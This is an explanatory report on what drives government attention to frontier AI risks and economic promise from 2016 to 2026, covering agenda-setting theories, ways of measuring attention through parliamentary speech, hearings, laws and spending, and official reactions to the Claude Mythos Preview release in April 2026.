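# What Drives Government Attention to the Risks and the Economic Promise of Frontier AI

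## What government attention is, and how it moved from 2016 to 2026

Government attention is the time, speech, staff and money that people in power give to an issue, whether or not they act on it. National governments have given artificial intelligence (AI) a good deal of attention since about 2016. For several years they treated it mainly as a source of economic growth. In 2023 some also began to treat it as a possible source of catastrophe. Most of that alarm gave way to plans for growth in 2025, then returned in 2026.

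The alarm concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. In June 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) listed GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 among the leading models of the past year, and by the end of 2026 none of these was still at the frontier. Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from frontier models. It covers their misuse for cyber or biological attacks and the loss of human control over them.

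When many governments speak of the risks of AI, they mean a wider range of harms than those from frontier AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, identifies electoral disinformation, algorithmic bias, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs as harms already emerging there. A government can work hard on all of these without paying attention to frontier AI safety.

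### Why attention is scarce

Governments rarely lack information about problems. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005), a study of how the US government sets priorities, describes policymakers constantly receiving large amounts of information from agencies, interest groups, think tanks, academics and citizens. Much of it is biased or ambiguous, and sorting it is harder than finding more. Political scientists call this sorting "agenda setting". It determines which issues government takes up and which it leaves alone.

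Government attention is scarce at the top. Herbert Simon, whose work on decision-making underlies most of this literature, distinguished serial processing, in which a person attends consciously to one thing at a time, from parallel processing, in which an organisation divides its work among many units. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, apply this distinction to government. Specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups handle thousands of issues at once, mostly out of public view, while the president and Congress take up the prominent ones one or a few at a time. Specialists can make small adjustments on their own, but a large policy change generally needs the president or Congress to take it up.

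As a result, the size of a government's response is a poor guide to the strength of the signal behind it. Decision-makers ignore some problems until they become severe and overreact to others on vague evidence. Jones and Baumgartner's example of overreaction is the Bush administration's attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction. The response also depends on what else is on the agenda, so a warning that would prompt action in a quiet year may prompt none in a busy one. A rise or fall in official concern about AI is therefore weak evidence that the danger has risen or fallen.

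### Attention, position and action

Attention is easy to confuse with a position, which is a view about what government should do, or with an action, which changes the state's rules, budget or institutions.

The British government gave frontier AI safety attention in November 2023, when it devoted its leaders' time and its officials' work to an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration placed no legal duty on anyone. The US vice-president, JD Vance, took a position at the Paris AI Action Summit in early 2025, when he told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." He had crossed the Atlantic to speak about AI, so the subject plainly had his attention, and he was expressing a view about which side of it deserved the time. Later that year, the US government took action by repealing the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that had sorted countries into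 three tiers for access to advanced chips.

How far attention turns into action depends a good deal on procedure. In the second of the *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson compared what Americans told Gallup was the country's most important problem with what federal institutions then produced. They expected federal activity to reflect public priorities more closely where "institutional friction", the difficulty that procedure adds to reaching a decision, was low. Differences in friction accounted for most of the pattern they found. Speeches and hearings face little friction and statutes face a lot, so a scare about AI should lead to speeches and hearings quickly and to statutes slowly, if at all.

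### Four theories of how issues rise and fall

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point. Kingdon built on a "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as the reverse. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework as three streams of activity in a political system. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals developed by people inside and outside government. The political stream contains the elections, pressure campaigns and shifts in public mood that make a proposal easier or harder to adopt. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which the three streams can be joined. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, money or reputation in a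 change, try to join them before the window closes.

The theory predicts that alarm about AI will achieve little by itself. A frightening new model may draw ministers' attention to a problem, but someone must already have a workable proposal, and the politics of the moment must allow it. Proposals drafted while governments are not paying attention should then shape what they do once they are. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends drafting blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible today, so that they are ready when interest returns.

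Later scholars split Kingdon's policy window in two. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a model by Herweg and others in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a separate "decision window" determines whether it passes. A 2024 revision by Øvald holds that the agenda window produces only a commitment, which different people must then bargain into law. Øvald's version seems more useful for AI, where promises have been more common than statutes.

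The theory's main weakness is that its terms are loosely defined. Kingdon's book has over 30,000 citations, but DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that scholars use its vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. After a law has passed, analysts can always find a policy window for it. A claim that a window opened for AI is therefore useful only if it rests on signs that were visible beforehand.

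Kingdon's framework also does not easily explain why most policies stay the same for years. Baumgartner and Jones addressed this with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010, first published in 1993). They argue that a subject often belongs to a "policy monopoly", a stable group of institutions and specialists whose control depends on a simple, favourable image of the subject. While the public accepts that image, the monopoly can withstand pressure for change. If a rival image spreads, outsiders begin to feel entitled to a say, and opponents take their case to whatever committee, court or state government will hear it. Each newcomer attracts others, and policy can then change abruptly.

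Civilian nuclear power in the United States is their best-known case, and the one closest to AI. In the 1950s it stood for economic progress and technical expertise. By the 1960s people associated it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the monopoly over it began to collapse. Crime policy shows how fast such a shift can be. In the late 1960s press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it began to move together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the main cause.

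For AI, this theory predicts long periods in which science and business departments manage the subject quietly under an image of progress, followed by an abrupt shift when danger becomes a serious rival image. A small event may trigger the shift if enough pressure has built up. Governments create new bodies during the shift, and these stay in place, often for decades, until a later shift removes them. The record of AI so far fits the predicted abruptness much better than the predicted stability. The dominant image of AI in Washington and London changed in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and a year or so is hardly long enough to count as an equilibrium. A policy monopoly may not yet have formed around frontier AI.

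The economist Anthony Downs expected attention to fade even when the problem stays. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, set out an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and some experts worry about it, but the public does not.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, which at the same time feels confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
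3. People come to see how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and some newer issue is usually arriving at the second stage.
5. The issue enters a long twilight of low attention with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes created at the peak mostly survive, so the average level of effort stays above where it began.

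Up to 2025, AI policy resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle. The alarm of 2023 came with considerable confidence in summits and testing institutes, and then governments began to consider the growth they might forgo. As Downs would have expected, the institutes survived the decline in attention, though under new names. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea against the record of US government organisation, found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. Britain founded its institute in 2023, the year of the alarm, which fits this pattern.

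The revival of 2026 is harder to fit into Downs's cycle. Downs allowed for revivals, but he also said the problems that go through the cycle share three features: only a minority suffers from them, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and they have no exciting qualities, or have lost them. Severe harm from frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, but it fails the third as long as companies keep releasing models that can do startling new things. Downs was also writing about social conditions that were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. AI capabilities have kept growing since the public noticed them, so a cycle driven by boredom may not apply.

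A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also bring interest groups into action, some to enlarge the issue and others to contain it. According to Signé's account of these findings, the effect depends on whether the public already cared about the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

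So an AI disaster would not necessarily move governments. A cyberattack in which nobody can say how much the AI contributed should draw less government attention than a smaller one with an obvious culprit, and companies would probably try to contain the issue while safety groups tried to expand it. Birkland's results may not apply to AI, however, because the events he studied did visible damage, whereas some of the events that most stirred governments about AI were product releases or test results that had hurt nobody when officials first heard of them. Whether a demonstration of what a model can do affects governments in the same way as an oil spill is an open question.

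The four theories are compatible in places, but they disagree about what should happen after a scare if nothing further goes wrong. Downs predicts that attention will decline, because the public tires and the costs become clear. Baumgartner and Jones predict that new institutions will hold policy near its new level. For Birkland, the outcome depends on the groups that the event mobilised, and for Kingdon, it depends on whether anyone got a proposal through before the policy window closed. Ten years of evidence on a single technology cannot show which theory is right. All four also grew out of research on the United States, mostly on domestic problems, and later tests of Kingdon's framework have tended to cover other fields. DeLeo and colleagues found that health, governance and the environment made up about two-thirds of 334 applications published between 2014 and 2022.

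### The phases from 2016 to 2026

National strategies came first, from 2016 to 2022. The Obama White House published a report on preparing for AI in October 2016, Canada and China announced national plans in 2017, and Britain followed with a full strategy in 2021. These documents were mostly about research, skills and growth.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the period of alarm ran through 2023 and 2024. In those two years, Britain held the Bletchley summit and, like the United States, set up an AI safety institute. The European Union adopted its AI Act, and leading companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

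In 2025 governments shifted their attention toward economic growth. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At their June summit in Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" and, as Shamir and Khullar complained, mostly left the governance of leading models out of their discussions.

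Alarm returned in April 2026 when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, a model from the US company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Whittlestone, writing while interest was low, had listed a stunning new capability among the things that might revive it. The US executive branch also changed its vocabulary. Since 29 September 2026 it has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although researchers use superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than people.

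These phases fit the United States and Britain best. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before the alarm of 2023, and the Act's obligations continued to take effect after the turn to growth in 2025. In Africa the sequence may not apply at all, since governments there may never have shared the alarm that others turned away from. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examines whether enthusiasm for AI in Africa has come with enough attention to its risks. It finds that longer-term dangers, such as the concentration of AI power and dependence on foreign infrastructure, are less visible in policy debate than the harms already under way.

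### Why risk and promise need two scales

Government attention to AI's risks and to its economic promise can rise together when AI takes a larger share of the agenda from other subjects. The two still sometimes compete, because an hour that a president spends on data centres is not available for biological weapons.

They also respond to different inputs. Signé reports a 2024 study in which Schiff examined whether public discussion of AI on social media leads US policymakers' attention. It did for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethics, even though policymakers' attention to ethics grew over the same period. Something other than public discussion must have driven that growth, and a single scale of attention to AI would have hidden this. Ethics here is much broader than frontier AI safety, so the finding does not apply directly to severe risks.

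The same development can raise government attention to both the risks and the economic promise of AI. Shamir and Khullar suggest that the rapid progress of AI models may explain why governments dropped joint safety frameworks in 2025 for national plans to exploit the technology. Ten months after they wrote, another advance in capability set off alarm. Framing, meaning how people describe an issue and so suggest who should deal with it, may account for part of the difference in reaction. An economics ministry can accurately describe a model that can find flaws in software as an asset, and a security agency can just as accurately describe it as a threat.

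Observers explain the swings differently. Whittlestone mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition, while Shamir and Khullar stress capability and the race to build infrastructure. For any such driver to have an effect, there must be a signal, someone must carry it to people in power, and they must respond. Each step can fail. The possible drivers are leaps in what AI can do, public warnings by researchers and company heads, advice from governments' own testing institutes, accidents and misuse, the promise of economic growth, rivalry between the United States and China, industry lobbying, domestic politics, and the example of other countries.

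## How attention is measured and what the counts show

Researchers cannot observe government attention directly, so they count words spoken in parliament, witnesses at hearings, laws, strategies, contracts and grants. Opinion polls and counts of lobbyists measure pressure on governments rather than attention. Most counts of attention rose steeply between 2016 and 2025, and governments almost certainly came to pay more attention to AI. The counts are much weaker evidence of whether governments were thinking about danger or growth, and some of the best-known figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

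### Words in parliament

The most familiar figure comes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. The research team searched each parliament's website for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted a session as one mention if the phrase appeared at all, regardless of how much of the session was about AI.

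The figure is therefore a count of sessions in which AI came up. A parliament that holds 200 sessions a year can never score more than 200, so the count would stop rising once AI came up in every session. The count also favours legislatures that hold many sessions and publish each one separately, which may partly explain why Spain led in 2024 with 314 mentions, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. For China the team could search only one document a year, the premier's report on the work of the government, so China can hardly score more than one whatever its leaders are discussing. The headline figure is often quoted without these details. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a web summary of the same findings, refers to "75 major countries", but the list includes Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands.

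The series seems to have stopped, since the policy chapter of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), does not include it. The published count ends in 2024, before the turn to growth in 2025 and the alarm of 2026, so it cannot help explain either.

Parliaments differ in how much they talk, so the share of speeches that mention AI is more informative than the number. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and identified those containing any word from a deliberately broad list covering AI, automation and algorithms. These speeches rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among them, the share that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

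Multiplying these figures shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19% to about 0.57% of all speech, which accounts for about 60% of the increase in speech on AI. All other AI subjects combined, from healthcare to catastrophe, rose from about 0.87% to 1.13%. More than three years after the release of ChatGPT, over 98% of speeches still did not touch on AI. Data collection ended in April 2026, the month Claude Mythos Preview arrived, so these figures do not cover the latest alarm.

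British data show that mentions of AI can spike without a scare. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar found 1,025 speeches mentioning AI in the UK Parliament between 2015 and July 2022, more than 250 of them in 2018. Parliament had debated a report from a House of Lords committee on AI that April, and AI had also become a catchphrase that members added to lists of promising technologies.

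Pretnar Žagar then added 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024 and grouped the sentences that mentioned AI by topic. A group about risk first appeared around the time of the Bletchley summit. This is some evidence that British attention shifted toward danger in 2023, but a difference in how the speeches were selected weakens it. The earlier set included any speech that mentioned AI, whereas the later speeches came from debates with AI in the title, where members are more likely to discuss its risks than when they mention it in passing.

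### Witnesses before Congress

US congressional committees have limited time for hearings, so the number of witnesses they call to testify about AI is a reasonable measure of how much of that time AI receives. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The growth since 2017 is twentyfold largely because the starting figure was so small. The jump in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, is more striking, as is the drop of about a fifth between 2023 and 2025.

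The chapter's highlights put this growth next to a rise in industry's share of witnesses from 13% to 37%. The 13% is for the whole 115th Congress, which sat in 2017 and 2018. It cannot describe only the five people of 2017, as the placement suggests, because one person in five is already 20%. In the 119th Congress, which began in 2025, industry's 37% amounts to about 38 people.

Over the same period, the share of witnesses from government fell from 35% to 10% and the share from universities from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although a mixed category that includes charities and campaign groups was slightly larger, at 38%. Companies may have increased their share because they now build most frontier models and know most about them, or because they worked harder to be heard, and the figures fit both explanations.

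A witness list records whom a committee chose to hear in public, but not who briefed it in private or what effect the testimony had. The subject categories are also too coarse to isolate frontier AI safety. There are twelve, with no category for severe or catastrophic risk. Testimony about losing control of AI could fall under either "general AI governance", which had 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025, or national security and defence, which had 74.

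### Laws and regulations

Laws measure government attention only indirectly, because they are actions that come after it. In 2024, members of Congress proposed 221 bills that mentioned AI, up from 171 the year before, and Congress passed four. State legislatures passed 49 such laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The gap between proposals and statutes in Congress is about what the research on institutional friction would predict. Counting only federal statutes would therefore miss most of Washington's interest in AI.

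Stanford HAI found 204 AI-related laws in 39 countries between 2016 and 2024 by searching the full text of legislation for "artificial intelligence". This method includes laws that are barely about AI, such as a French law on broadcasting and online piracy that qualifies because lawmakers amended it in 2024 to let the regulator use AI. It also counts a large defence bill with a dozen AI provisions only once. Countries whose parliaments talk more about AI generally pass more laws on it, but Belgium, Portugal and Russia are exceptions.

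The 2026 edition changed the method and narrowed its coverage to the G20, a group of large economies. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the new figures, describes the new method as automated searches of legislative websites, AI analysis of the legal texts, and manual checks. The counts changed considerably. The United States had 27 AI laws by the end of 2024 under the old method and 25 by the end of 2025 under the new one. Russia had been joint second with 20, but Stanford HAI now puts it among the countries that have passed very few. The two series are not comparable, because these declines come from the change in method rather than from repeals.

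Federal regulations show how a keyword count can rise while a government's work on safety shrinks. The AI Index searches the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence" and counts the rules and executive orders it finds. The total rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, and stood at 58 in 2025. The steps behind one part of that rise are as follows:

1. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It required developers of advanced models to report to the government. Under the keyword rule, it adds one to the total for 2023.
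2. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, the rule on chip exports. It adds one to 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, but the total does not go down.
3. Also in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order and issued another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order told agencies to suspend or rescind work done under the old one where it conflicted with the new policy. It adds one to 2025 as well.

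Total federal activity on AI more than doubled in two years, but in the same period the government withdrew its main instruction on the safety of advanced models. An increase in total activity therefore doesn't rule out a reduction in safety policy.

Keyword counts can also fall because terminology changes, even when attention has not fallen. If US agencies use the executive branch's new term, "super intelligence", in their rules, a search for the old term will find fewer rules, and the government will appear to be losing interest during a year of alarm.

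### Strategies and what they contain

Counts of national AI strategies mostly show how far the subject has spread. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024, and Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica are among the countries with recent ones. Stanford HAI cautions that the data record what governments have published and should be read as a sign of what they intend to do. A strategy also requires only a short period of attention, and a government that has produced one can stay on the list for years without doing anything further.

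Reading the documents takes longer than counting them but reveals much more. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 documents that the US government had listed as its key AI strategy papers from 2016 to 2020. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions, events and frames it contained.

The innovation frame, which presents AI as a source of growth, appeared in 59 of the documents, the ethics frame in 57 and the geopolitics frame in 37. The gap between innovation and ethics was much wider when Schiff looked at which frame each document used most often. Innovation came first in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Many documents raised ethical concerns in their opening pages but left them out of their specific proposals. Others treated public trust mainly as a way to speed up adoption.

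The AI Index counts at most one mention per session, so it also records only whether a subject came up, and it probably has the same flaw. If a parliament spends a morning on data centres and one member says a sentence about catastrophic risk, this kind of test counts each subject once.

Schiff also recorded which events the documents cited. Almost 96% were events such as technical advances, military developments and adoption by industry. Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, and the public warnings of well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. The problem mentioned most often was the risk of failing to realise AI's benefits. Judging by these documents, opportunity rather than alarm drove federal attention in those years.

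The study has clear limits. Schiff coded the documents alone, so there is no check on whether a second reader would have agreed. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, and they end two years before ChatGPT was released. Schiff used "ethics" to cover fairness, rights and inequality, and put safety in a "hybrid" class because the documents so often justified it on economic or strategic grounds.

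### Money and staff

Spending should be a better sign of priorities than words, since money a government spends on AI cannot be spent on something else. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government committed about $5.9 billion to AI-related grants, contracts and similar agreements in 2024, roughly a fifth more than in 2023. European governments signed AI-related contracts worth about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain. The American and European totals cannot be compared, because the European figures often record the maximum value of a contract instead of what was spent, and they leave out grants, which make up most of the American total.

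The contract figures also change considerably between editions. The 2025 edition put British contracts from 2013 to 2023 at about $570 million, while the 2026 figures imply over $1.1 billion for the same years. The estimate for American contracts over that period fell from $5.2 billion to about $3.2 billion. Given revisions of this size, small differences between countries or years mean very little.

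The totals also combine different purposes. From 2013 to 2023, the health department awarded 44% of federal AI grant money and the National Science Foundation another 28%. Much of this presumably paid for research that used AI as a tool. The budgets of testing institutes such as AISI are a closer measure of spending on frontier safety.

Staff are even harder to count, and nobody seems to publish a comparable figure for how many officials work on AI. A rough substitute is the number of US federal agencies that issued AI-related regulations, which rose from 17 in 2022 to 21 in 2023 and 42 in 2024. This suggests that attention to AI was spreading through the specialist parts of government.

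The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulatory actions in 2025, whereas the health department had led in 2024 with 14 of 59. Presidential attention, the scarcest kind, may therefore have increased greatly even though the total barely changed. The increase went largely to growth and competition, judging by the orders that Stanford HAI describes, which dealt with American leadership, exports, education and the removal of state laws.

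### Counting politicians instead of documents

Another approach is to identify which politicians are paying attention. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to do this for every member of Congress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The author had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China.

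About 20 members of Congress, some 4%, took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter. Belief in AGI showed no obvious party divide, though most of the members with the highest scores for concern about existential risk were Democrats. Most members who spoke about AI brought up China.

Politicians who take AGI seriously don't always worry about its safety. The author names 21 members who take it seriously, and describes about a third of them, including Senators Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, as concerned mainly with winning a race against China. A count of politicians who take advanced AI seriously would therefore mix people who might want to slow it down with people who want it built faster.

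The scores are noisy, as the author concedes, because a language model asked for a number between 0 and 100 does not answer very consistently. The author checked many of the quotations, found at least one small mistake, and looked over a sample of the scores. A commenter who works in policy gave a more basic warning that politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The finding that few members had said anything serious about AGI by January 2026 seems fairly safe, but the ranking of individual members does not. The exercise was also done only once, three months before the alarm of April 2026, and there is little reason not to repeat it, since that would cost about $300.

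*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, and its main finding was also silence among politicians. A keyword search produced 318 articles, but reading them showed that only 74 were really about AI. The rest mentioned it in passing. Nobody has checked the AI Index's count of parliamentary mentions in this way.

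Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people in business 15 and politicians 14. Three readers sorted the articles by whether their central argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased police software, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Articles about short-term risk became noticeably more common after the release of ChatGPT, while the number about long-term risk rose more slowly. None of the politicians wrote about long-term risk, and nine of the 14 made no argument about risk.

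These numbers are small and come from one country, and newspaper articles measure public debate, which is only an indirect sign of government attention. Still, they suggest that alarm about AI can grow in a country's newspapers while its politicians leave the subject to others. Bruinsma and colleagues thought that the important decisions were being made at the EU level, which would give Swedish politicians less reason to speak.

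### No count separates safety from growth

The most useful figure would be a yearly count, for several countries, of how often policymakers discuss severe risks from frontier AI and how often they discuss its economic promise, but no such series appears to exist. The AI Index does not sort its mentions by subject. Schiff's analysis separates frames but covers one country up to 2020, and the scores for Congress cover a single point in time.

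Chueri and Törnberg come closest, though only for AI and work. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the 19,411 speeches found by their keyword search, 5,317 of which concerned work. The model recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both. To check the results, a human coder labelled 538 speeches, and the model's labels for relevance matched the coder's in 97.8% of cases. This makes their method much more trustworthy than a keyword search alone.

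A speech could count as raising both threats and opportunities. This mattered for social democratic parties, which raised the two at similar rates and would have looked lukewarm on a single scale from fear to enthusiasm. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, while 80 to 86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunity. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed, and regulation or restriction made up 21.8%.

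Frontier AI safety does not include job losses, so these proportions cannot replace the missing series. But the same method could produce that series if someone gave the model different categories.

They found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour its adoption, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. This matters for counts of parliamentary speech because most published totals combine government and opposition speeches. A total can therefore rise because opposition members make more speeches about danger, even if the government's attention has not changed.

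## Perceived leaps in what AI can do

The two sharpest rises in official alarm about AI, in 2023 and in April 2026, each came after a company unveiled a model that could do something startling. The steady improvement in AI over the years before each had drawn much less notice. Gradual signals, such as a benchmark score that rises a few points with each new model, give nobody a reason to act this month instead of next. Officials seem to respond mainly to threshold signals, which are claims that AI can now do something it could not do before, whether or not the underlying technology has suddenly improved.

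### How a technical result reaches a minister

A technical advance generally gets a government's attention in four steps. A company releases or demonstrates a model. Someone connects the result to something officials already fear or want, since a finance minister who would ignore a score on a hacking test may well listen to a warning about banks. Someone briefs officials. A senior person who can call a meeting takes up the matter. The steps can overlap or change order.

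Politicians needed hardly any briefing on ChatGPT because they could try it for themselves. The technology was less new than it seemed, because OpenAI had offered access to similar language models since 2020. Much of the novelty was a free chat window that anyone could use. GPT-4, a clearly stronger model, followed in March 2023, so people who had only just noticed the technology also saw how fast it was improving.

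President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The two releases almost certainly helped bring it about. But prominent researchers and company heads also issued public warnings in the spring of 2023, and it is hard to separate the models' effect from that of the warnings.

### Whether talk of a slowdown lowered concern in 2025

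If apparent leaps in AI raise concern, an apparent stall should lower it, but the timing of governments' turn toward growth in 2025 fits this poorly. Talk of a slowdown that year was loudest after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August. Before that, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, Vance dismissed talk of safety in Paris in February, and the US institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in June. Speculation in late 2024 about diminishing returns from ever larger models came early enough to matter, but the change of president explains the same events more simply.

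Statements from the time also give the slowdown theory little support. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, many Trump officials then believed that AI's capabilities were greatly overstated, which is some evidence that low estimates of the technology went with low concern. But Vance warned in Paris that heavy regulation might kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off", and someone who expected a plateau is unlikely to have said that. Talk of a slowdown may have made safety easier to ignore later in the year, but almost the only evidence for this is that the two happened at around the same time.

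### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in a few weeks that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

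Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released their frontier models.

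The company itself explained much of why these abilities mattered to governments. It warned that their spread could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. It also said the abilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials before the announcement. According to a CNBC story relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies a week before the release about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. If the story is right, two of the most senior people in the government were working on the problem before press coverage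 of the announcement could have prompted them to.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting at the Treasury with the heads of the largest US banks. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry gathering, which helps explain the speed. At the time the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), people familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the stability of the financial system and was separate from that fight.

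The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. This is an unusually clear case of one issue displacing others. But many of those discussing the model had no direct knowledge of it. Most European regulators had not been able to test it, and one senior Europe-based banker thought it too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true.

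The matter reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April with Bessent present. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Trump adviser said the meeting was needed because everyone was complaining, and Wiles had to hear Amodei out and work out how much of it was nonsense. Another official complained that Anthropic was successfully using the model to find friends in government. Both sides called the meeting productive. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). If he meant it, the issue did not yet have Trump's attention, though it had that of nearly everyone around him.

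By the end of April, attention to the danger and the opportunity had risen together, often in the same departments, and the administration was trying both to restrict Mythos and to get more of it. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, citing security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well. Other officials were looking for ways around the government's own restrictions on Anthropic so that agencies could use the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it to search Microsoft products for flaws.

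### From alarm to a voluntary order

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The agreements are weaker evidence of Mythos's influence than press coverage suggested. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships, and mentions more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had already completed. The White House cyber office was also drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source who said this work had begun before Mythos. Alarm over Mythos probably raised the priority of existing projects more than it led to new ones.

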